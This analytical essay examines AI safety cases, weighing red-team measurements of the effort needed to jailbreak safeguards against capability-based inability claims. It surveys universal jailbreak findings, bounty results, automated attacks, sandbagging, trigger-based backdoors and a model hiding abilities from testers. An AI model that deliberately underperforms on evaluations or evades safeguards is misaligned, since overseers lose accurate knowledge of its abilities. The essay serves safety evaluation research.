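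*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared attacks on single safeguards with attacks on a full stack, using small, old open models. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, estimates built from the separate tests overstated the full stack's strength. One classifier provided nearly all the protection. It cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a second kind, even though the second attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget. A safeguard's measured strength therefore depends partly on the attack used to test it.

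The 2025 safety case largely avoids the independence problem because its red team attacks the refusals and filters together. If one jailbreak defeats them all, the time the testers record directly reflects this. Even the ban penalty depends on what the system would have detected during the same attack, so a jailbreak that evades the filters also lets the tester avoid bans. The choice of testers remains a problem.

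### Testers and attackers

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are better at evading safeguards than the average novice, so that real novices will take at least as long. They don't claim that red-teamers behave just like criminals. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and gives them at least as much information as attackers would have. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, because a successful attack might delay a profitable release. The developer also drops contractors who perform much worse than their colleagues and recruits outsiders through a bug bounty, which pays people who report jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute similarly advises developers to have third parties gather or check the evidence.

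These precautions make sense for the typical novice, but one who knows little biology may be excellent at jailbreaking. Attackers can also specialise, with one person finding a method and selling it to another. The safety case allows for this by including a budget for testers to buy jailbreaks, but they can only buy what sellers are willing to offer them.

The effort an attack takes depends heavily on the attacker's skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, then 500 combinations put together with expert guidance.

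| Model | Random combinations that worked | Cost per jailbreak, random search | Expert-guided combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | about $58 | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | about $278 | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none | only a lower bound | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none | only a lower bound | none |

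These results support the view that developers can measure attacker effort, since the same procedure clearly separates weak safeguards from stronger ones. But estimates of effort can depend heavily on who is searching for attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert guidance raised the success rate about 26-fold. For the two models that resisted, the lower bounds apply only to attackers who follow the same procedure. Timm and colleagues left out potentially more powerful methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers.

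They also point out that terrorists whom one model refuses to help could look for another that will. This complicates the uplift calculation. If a rival model with weak safeguards is equally capable, 1.1% of the 1,000 attackers would already succeed without the new model, and releasing it might not raise that rate, even with no safeguards. The new model would then pass the test because attacks were already more likely to succeed without it.

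A different worry is that the best attackers may be waiting. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models someone who has found a jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. Let *h* be the time in which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of ceasing to work, and *τ* the time in which AI capabilities double. If the value of misuse rises by the same amount with each doubling, the attacker gains most by waiting for:

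*h*/ln 2 − *τ*

or by not waiting at all if this is negative. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then worth saving for about 13 months, while one with a half-life below three months is worth using at once.

If attackers do behave like this, the attacks that developers see in ordinary use make safeguards look stronger than they are. Paid red teams are less affected, because their members earn their bonus by succeeding now. But a bug bounty has to compete with what the jailbreak might be worth later. A saved jailbreak does no harm until it is used, so it mainly threatens the next model's safety case, especially if the developer reuses the old safeguards and test results.

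### When a jailbreak spreads

The uplift model treats each attempt as independent. This is reasonable as long as every attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards, but a single published method can help all of them. Clymer and colleagues note that the people who find and share such methods may not want to misuse the model themselves.

Their main answer is to fix jailbreaks quickly. In the example of 1,000 attackers, suppose that successes accumulate evenly over the year and that a published jailbreak raises the share of attackers who get past the safeguards from 5% to 80% until the developer fixes it. If the fix takes one day, the yearly total rises from 0.5 added successes to about 0.52. If it takes 30 days, the total reaches 1.1, just over the limit of one. The total stays within the limit for up to about 24 days of exposure a year, whether from one slow repair or several quick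 ones.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a novice who gains access today still has weeks of work ahead. Clymer and colleagues account for this delay by simulating many attempts that start at random times. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak removes all protection on a chosen day, and they track how the risk changes. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has time to spare, even if the response is to restrict access. But they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, and news of a working method might attract more.

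Rapid patching has two other weaknesses. A developer can only fix a jailbreak it has detected, so the exposure begins when an attacker first uses the method, which may be long before anyone reports it. Patching also can't take back answers the model has already given. The safety case relies on daily retraining and assumes that a novice benefits from only a few answers a day, and so won't get far before the next update. That assumption is plausible if each question depends on the result of the last experiment, but less so if an attacker can plan ahead and collect a month's worth of answers in one evening.

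To test patching, Clymer and colleagues suggest taking a jailbreak that a tester has found, making several variations of it and giving each to a different tester. This shows whether a patch blocks the whole family of attacks or just the original wording.

Monitoring and bans help most when the harm takes many requests. Suppose that monitoring catches 2% of the harmful requests that get past the filters, that each catch is independent, and that a single catch leads to a ban the attacker can't get around. An attacker who needs 200 answers then has less than a 2% chance of getting them all, while one who needs five has about a 90% chance. Independence is again the doubtful assumption, since a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time.

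The case for measuring effort is much stronger for some harms than others. Clymer and colleagues say that their safety case is difficult to justify when a small number of requests could cause significant harm. A one-month limit on repairs is also too long if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave open how to handle such threats.

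## The case that inability claims also rest on untested effort

An inability claim covers every realistic way of using a model, but testers can only try some of them. If the restaurant's testers ask the first chatbot for fifty candidate sauces and none comes close to the secret recipe, a rival chain could still ask for five thousand and have a chef taste each one. A third position in the debate builds on this gap. A developer who claims that a model can't help with some harm has tried to get that help, failed and concluded that it can't be done. A developer who makes a safeguard claim because a red team found no jailbreak is reasoning in much the same way. Anyone who rejects safeguard claims because nobody has tested attackers' full effort should therefore be equally suspicious of inability claims.

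Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. A model that fails a task might succeed with better prompts, new tools or more training, and better software around an unchanged model has already multiplied its score on one cybersecurity test. A model might also have some of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest from material in a user's prompt.

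### What an inability claim assumes

Testers who follow the method of Clymer and colleagues can directly observe that a model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. To infer from this what the model can't do for anyone, the developer needs five more premises, each of which can be false even if the test went perfectly: that the testers have listed the ways to cause the harm, that the proxy tasks are a fair test of them, that fine-tuning works, that the model stays incapable while in use, and that the testers are skilled enough compared with the users.

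A proxy task is only useful if every route to the harm requires the ability it tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that an unexpected route would make the test irrelevant. Suppose testers check whether a model can find flaws in a power company's software, and it can't. An attacker might instead use the model to write a convincing email that gets an engineer to reveal a password.

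Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability for several reasons. Testers usually train the model on examples of people doing the task, but the model might be better at a method no person would use. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the training run may go badly. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do. Testers can also try reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds. But it can't reward a method the model never tries, so failure with this technique is weaker evidence of inability.

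The need to compare testers with users is the biggest problem for the view that only inability claims hold. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will inevitably miss some routes to harm, so a developer has to argue that the testers are "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users. That argument requires estimates of who those users are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause harm, which are the same estimates a developer needs to make a safeguard claim.

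The word "realistic" in the formal definition of an inability claim given earlier implies a limit on effort. With enough money and data, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything, so a developer has to rule out some ways of using the model as too expensive to worry about. Buhl and colleagues did this when they set limits on future prompting and training.

### From a cyberattack to a test score

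Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of whom worked at the UK government's AI institute, show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) how a developer could build an inability argument about cyberattacks. The paper gives the full version of the template mentioned earlier, in which a non-expert uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure.

The safety case starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into a claim about familiar kinds of attack and a claim about new ones. Nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears and take the model offline in an emergency. These measures are safeguards in the sense used so far, so even this carefully built inability case relies partly on them.

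For familiar attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the easiest ones. If the model can't help with an attack that takes little skill, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. In the worked example, the model gives too much uplift if it lets a technical non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the developer should ideally give the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only a search engine.

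The model can attempt the exercises alone, with hints from a person, or as an assistant to a human player. Even if it scores below the apprentice level in all three settings, the developer still has to show that the score reflects what the model can do. The template divides under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out the model's full ability, into two kinds.

The first is ordinary under-elicitation, where the testers didn't try hard enough. Modest effort may be enough if the expected attacker is a novice, but for a sophisticated group the testers should use the best methods available. They write prompts, add tools such as a web browser, fine-tune the model, look at where it fails and try again. They stop when the model no longer fails for silly reasons and further work brings little improvement.

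The second is sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms during a test. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. Their main evidence against it would come from fine-tuning the model. This assumes that a model couldn't resist the training without a sudden jump in ability, which the developer might notice by tracking how earlier models in the same family improved.

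They also list places where the argument could fail:

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Watching for new kinds of attack | Harm happens faster than the developer can notice and respond |
| Taking the model offline | The developer has strong commercial reasons not to |
| Listing familiar attacks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Choosing proxy tasks | Testers under pressure choose tasks the model does badly on |
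| Adding up scores | The total hides abilities that matter in combination |
| Keeping up with elicitation methods | Outsiders don't publish their improvements |
| Fine-tuning | Attackers have better training data, such as a private collection of software flaws |
| Ruling out sandbagging | A scheming model gets past fine-tuning after a sudden jump in ability |

Several of these failures occur when someone outside the company knows more or tries harder than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark conservatively, so that moderate improvements made outside the company don't make the model dangerous.

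The number of steps also limits how confident a developer can be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of the template, which covers detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. All seven components of this piece have to hold. If they are independent and a developer is 90% sure of each, it can be only about 48% sure of the whole piece (0.9⁷). To be 95% sure, it would have to be about 99.3% sure of every component. Barrett and colleagues note that several independent lines of argument for the same claim could ease this requirement. The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard case with as many steps, so it is a reason to be cautious about both.

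### Why both tests err in the same direction

Let *W* be the set of all realistic ways of using a model and *A* the smaller set that testers actually try. The best result among the ways they tried can't be higher than the best result among all of them:

max *u(w)* over *A* ≤ max *u(w)* over *W*

A measured score is therefore a lower bound on the uplift the model can give. Red teams test safeguards by measuring how much effort a successful attack takes. Their result is an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, because there may be an easier attack that they did not find. Incomplete testing makes the model look safer than it is, either by understating its capability or by overstating the strength of its safeguards.

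Capability tests and attacks on safeguards can both prove danger with a single example, but neither can prove safety by failing to find one. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, it has that ability, and if a tester gets past a filter, the filter can fail. A failed capability test shows only that this team, with these tools, didn't get the model to do the task, and a failed attack shows only that this team didn't get past the safeguards. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues similarly that unless researchers state how they drew out a model's abilities, a published claim about what the model can do is really a claim about their test configuration.

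At least one major developer accepts that its own tests may understate a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do.

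Rare failures are as much of a problem here as they were for the red team with 3,000 clean hours. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an unsafe model that behaves exactly like a safe one except when a rare trigger appears in the input. If a test of random questions includes no trigger, both models give the same answers. Testers who search for triggers may do better, but they have to know what to look for.

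A clean result still has some value. Kaur calculates how much a benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful answers should change an observer's mind. It shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 in favour of a 0.5% rate of harmful answers over a 1% rate, but by a factor of only about 1.3 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%. Kaur also finds that a clean result barely shifts the odds on whether any method at all could get a rare harmful answer out of the model, however many prompts the testers use, while one reproducible failure can settle the question. An inability claim is much closer to this last question.

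An outside review of a published inability case found this gap in practice. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The case concerned misalignment rather than misuse, but it relied on the same kind of evidence, a model failing proxy tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the work of six reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in actual use. The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy and had little contact with the company, so their findings present one side of the argument. Even so, better scores on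 the same tasks would probably not have closed the gap.

### When the model holds back

Sandbagging makes a capability test harder to interpret, because something other than the testers' effort may be limiting the result. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose hacking abilities pose a very high risk. The model deliberately does badly in the tests, so its developer rates the risk as medium.

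Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalizes this problem. Suppose a grader can tell a beginner's answers from an apprentice's. A model that understands how the grader marks, and can tell apart everything the grader can, can hand in exactly what a beginner would write, so the grader can't distinguish it from a real beginner. A beginner can't pass as an apprentice in the same way, because a model that can't see the difference between two questions must answer them identically, and a grader who does see the difference can catch it. Good test results can therefore establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues for inability from a model's behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperated with the test.

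The proof makes generous assumptions about the model, because it considers only whether a strategy for hiding an ability exists, not whether a real model could work out that strategy and follow it perfectly. It also treats a fine-tuned model as a new model, so it does not rule out that further training would stop the model from hiding the ability.

Sandbagging also matters less when the concern is human misuse. As Barnett and Thiergart note, testers then need to find only the abilities that people can draw out. If a model hides its knowledge of hacking from everyone, attackers get no uplift from it. The danger is a model that can tell testers from ordinary users and helps only the users. An attacker might also find a way to stop the model from holding back, in which case the attacker's effort has again outdone the testers'.

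### A margin of safety

A developer can't test everything, but it can leave room for what it missed. The margin of safety is the distance between the model's measured performance and the level judged dangerous. An inability claim holds if:

measured score + largest plausible elicitation gain < dangerous level

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it scored 50 on a set of hacking exercises, and it scores 20 when tested. The claim that it can't reach the dangerous level holds if better elicitation could add at most 25 points, for a score of 45, but fails if it could add 35, for a score of 55. The test result is the same in both cases, so judging the claim depends on estimating how much other people could raise the score with more effort or better ideas.

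The conservative pass mark that Goemans and colleagues recommend has the same effect as adding 25 points to the model's score. The developer sets the pass mark 25 points below the dangerous level, so the model must score below 25.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has outlined research that could help developers choose a margin for improvements made after training. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their tests, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

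Choosing the largest plausible gain is difficult. A developer can look at how much better elicitation improved earlier models, but the next technique may be of a different kind. Simply adding a gain to the current score can also mislead if the task has many steps. If an attack takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. A better tool that raises success on each step to 95% raises the completion rate to about 60%. A seemingly modest improvement has moved the score from far below 50 to above it. This is one reason to follow the advice of Clymer and colleagues and also measure performance on the component tasks and on easier versions of the whole task. A model that fails even the easy versions has a much more convincing margin than one that fails only at the last step.

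Safeguard claims can have a margin too. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop attackers who spend up to 200 hours, and its red team needs 1,000 hours to find a jailbreak. If real attackers are at most four times as fast, they need at least 250 hours and the claim holds. If they could be ten times as fast, they might need only 100 hours and it fails. In both cases, the developer has replaced a claim about every possible attacker with an estimate of how much better attackers could be than its own testers.

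### Can testers do better than attackers?

For many models, the symmetry is incomplete because the developer controls what attackers can use, which puts testers and attackers in different positions.

A developer's testers can switch off every filter, train the refusals out of the model and fine-tune it on the dangerous task. They may also have tools that the company hasn't released. An attacker who reaches the model through a website has to get past the safeguards before trying to draw out its best performance. Red teams that attack safeguards can also have advantages, such as the full knowledge of the defences that Shah and colleagues describe, but they still have to find an attack that works, which capability testers don't need to do.

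Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could in principle show that a current model doesn't add to the risk of misuse, but only if testers find every route to harm that malicious people could exploit and are better than those people at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers may have that advantage only if attackers lack access to some of the testers' models and tools. Their companion paper describes such an arrangement, in which testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing tests fell well short, and that testers were extremely likely to overlook important routes to harm or fail to draw out the models' full abilities.

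Whether the conditions hold depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to be able to outperform amateurs who lack money and expertise. A hostile government might have specialists and data that no company can match, and because its abilities are secret, testers can't easily tell whether they have done enough. Such a government may have little reason to use a model that is no better than its own staff, but that changes if the model exceeds human ability or makes it cheap to automate large-scale attacks.

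Users as a group can spend far more hours eliciting a model's capabilities than a company's staff can, just as they can when looking for jailbreaks. In one respect the group is even larger for elicitation, since honest users also want the best performance from a model. A programmer who publishes a better tool for finding bugs may unintentionally help someone who wants to exploit them. But honest people tend to share their improvements openly, while someone who has found a jailbreak has more reason to keep quiet. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques, which would let a developer learn about many of them and repeat its tests.

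According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers have essentially no advantage over attackers once a model's weights are published or leaked. They add that preventing theft becomes critical if a safety case depends on access that only testers have. In 2024, they cited experts who believed that determined governments could already steal the weights of leading models.

This is a problem for anyone who wants inability claims to be independent of safeguards. An inability claim is meant to hold even if the model is published, and Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a requirement for control arguments, not for inability arguments. If a developer says its testers did better than any attacker could because attackers can't fine-tune the model, the claim depends on restricted access and good security, and it may fail if they do. To make a strict inability claim, the developer has to assume that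 attackers can do everything its testers did and keep working after the testers stop, so the safety margin has to cover whatever attackers could gain from that extra work.

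## How much attacker effort safeguards have withstood

Several groups have measured *c(w)*, the effort an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most direct evidence, because its red team works with leading developers and searches for universal jailbreaks as an attacker would. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

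The report also describes progress. AISI compared two unnamed models released six months apart. In each test, an expert attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, looking for a universal jailbreak that would make the model comply with most of the requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Breaking the first model's safeguards took 10 minutes because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a jailbreak nobody had used before.

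The strength of safeguards also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same red team's work, Davies (2025) gave times for different harms and different companies:

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older model) | over 7 hours (newer model) |
| One model, different harms | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
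| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

A developer could therefore have a respectable safeguard claim about biological weapons and almost none about other harms for the same model. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. Timm and colleagues saw a similar pattern when xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. With expert guidance, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas they tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

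AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, rather than to how capable their models are. In a public competition to attack many models, scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but this effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold change that followed when companies added safeguards such as monitoring.

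These times are rough, as Davies himself says, and another expert might have needed two hours or twenty. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it didn't measure how much longer. It also cautions that a model that complies may not give accurate information that a novice could use. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues requires a curve relating attackers' effort to their success, and a single expert's time provides only one point on that curve.

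### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial in which 183 people spent two months attacking a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prototype used classifiers trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, and Anthropic wanted to know whether they would stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants knew the system's general design. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

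The announcement reports more than 3,000 hours of effort. The research paper of the same name, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. With no universal jailbreak found in 4,720 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one per 1,600 hours of similar effort. Uncertainty about the hours alone means this bound could range from about one per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500.

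The prototype was also impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The excess refusals matter because a filter that blocks everything would withstand any amount of red-teaming. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a test of this version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the two months of human attacks were on the prototype, so the results of those attacks may not apply to the newer version.

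In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model protected by safeguards for a week. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it considered borderline universal.

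Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

One find in 3,700 hours gives only a very imprecise estimate of the underlying rate. If finds come at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. The timing also casts doubt on a constant rate, because all four complete passes came in the last two of the seven days. If each pass had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Participants had eight levels to get through and presumably learned as they went. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on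 the third day, which may have attracted more effort. Either way, another week might have produced more jailbreaks per hour than the first.

The company's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports more bounties on four systems. Red-teamers again had to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The paper counts an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

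| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The final system withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic and would add about 1% to computing costs. The drop in false positives and computing costs is much better established than the gain in robustness over the previous systems. If high-risk vulnerabilities had appeared at the earliest design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance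 of one or none. The bounties also differed in their questions and rewards. For the last two systems, the paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that gets detail similar to an unguarded model's. For the first two, it mentions half that detail, which may be a lower bar.

The paper also reports that red-teamers took an average of 27 hours, by their own account, to find the four universal jailbreaks in the earlier design. This figure measures the time spent by successful attackers, whereas the thousands of hours that produced nothing are a total across all participants. If 100 people each spend 27 hours on a system and one of them succeeds, the time to discovery is 27 hours, but the effort per discovery is 2,700 hours. A developer who wants to know how much a crowd will find needs the larger figure, while the smaller one is more relevant to a skilled attacker deciding whether to try.

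The attacker's skill matters a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reported an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries. That attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. *c(w)* would be very different for someone who had the finished attack than for someone who had to invent it.

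### Success rates and the cost of an attack

Most academic tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works within a fixed number of tries. The attacks themselves are often fixed in advance, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, though the original reports had found almost no failures.

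Fixing the number of tries causes a separate problem, because the apparent difference between two models then depends on a limit that the tester chose, perhaps for convenience. Suppose one model's safeguards fail on the first try and another's on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both. With a limit of five, it is 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

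*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to slower successes. An attack that works on the first query counts in full, and the credit falls with the square of the number of extra steps. This scoring separates the two models in the example, but it treats every step as the same effort, even though one method may send a prepared prompt while another does a lot of computation before each attempt.

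Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those needed to run the target model, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges whether the attack worked. For each limit on the number of queries, they plot the share of attacks that succeed against the average computation used up to that point. From this curve they read off the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate. If the attack doesn't reach 50% within the query limit, they record the computation needed as infinite, though a longer attack might get there.

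They tried three attacks on small open models, with up to ten queries each. The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, show what a success rate can hide:

| Model size (parameters) | Cheapest attack: success rate | Cheapest attack: operations to reach 50% | Most expensive attack: success rate | Most expensive attack: operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
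| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8 trillion | 99% | 20 trillion |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13 trillion | 81% | 174 trillion |
| 7 billion | 94% | 23 trillion | 73% | 400 trillion |

The least demanding attack succeeds almost as often against the largest model as against the smallest. However, the effort it requires nearly triples between the two models, and the effort required by the most demanding attack rises 20-fold. An attacker would sensibly choose the least demanding attack, so defences that only make the most demanding one harder add little to *c(w)*.

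Part of the increase comes from model size rather than better resistance. A model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times as much computation to read or write each word, so attacking it takes more computation even if the number of tries stays the same. Attackers using a hosted model pay the company's price per query, which may not closely match the computation used. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that operations can be converted into money, energy or time once the hardware and contract are known. The conversion leaves out human work, which was the main expense in AISI's $330 attack.

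The effort needed for a successful attack varied up to fivefold between types of harm in the same model, so a developer who looks only at the average can miss an easy route to the harm that matters most. In the Tulu 3 model family, later training made the model easier to attack. Two of the three attacks failed to reach a 50% success rate within ten queries after an early stage of fine-tuning, but all three reached it on the final version. A measurement of attacker effort therefore applies only to the version that the red team attacked, and the developer has to repeat it after further training.

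### What a successful jailbreak yields

An attacker who gets past the safeguards might still receive poor answers, because jailbreaks can make a model worse at its task, a loss researchers call a "jailbreak tax". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. If all jailbreaks reduced accuracy this much, a developer could reasonably claim that even successful attackers would get much less uplift.

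Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether jailbreaks made five Claude models less capable. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and measured performance on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. To avoid underestimating what an attacker could get, they tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score.

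When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it could think for as long as possible. Even under a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker who can jailbreak a new model may therefore get more from it than from an older model with no safeguards.

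The 7.7% figure is an average over all 28 jailbreaks, most of which rarely got past Anthropic's latest classifier. When Zhu and colleagues tested 25 harmful biology requests, some complicated attacks evaded the classifier 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third. Defenders would want evasion to have this effect, but AISI's automated attack evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced performance by less than 5% on all three models that used the classifiers, and improving its evasion did not make the answers worse.

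The loss may be larger for long tasks. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required reasoning than on questions that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors may accumulate, but they have not tested this. A 5% loss on each of ten steps would produce a total loss of about 40%, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Multiple-choice scores could therefore overstate how much help an attacker gets with a long project.

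Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still recommend that safety cases for the strongest models not rely on jailbreaks making the models much less capable. This makes a safeguard claim harder for their employer to defend. Their recommendation implies that *u(w)* for the best attacks is close to the uplift from the unguarded model, so the claim has to rest almost entirely on *c(w)*.

### Stronger targets and stronger attackers

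Attacks might get harder as models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers. They first removed the attackers' own refusals, then gave each attacker up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

More capable attackers succeeded more often. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. An attacker did well while it was at least as capable as the target, and its success rate fell quickly once the target became more capable. Panfilov and colleagues predict that any attacker whose ability stays the same, such as a human, will become less effective as models improve.

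This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that capability has little to do with robustness. The attackers may explain part of the difference. AISI's data came from human competitors, who could adapt in ways that the attacking models could not. Panfilov and colleagues see the steep fall in attack success only once a target is more capable than its attacker. They leave four early Llama models out of their main curve for targets because these were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. They attribute that resistance to heavy safety training, which fits AISI's view that a company's investment matters most. AISI adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it becomes more capable than the system monitoring it.

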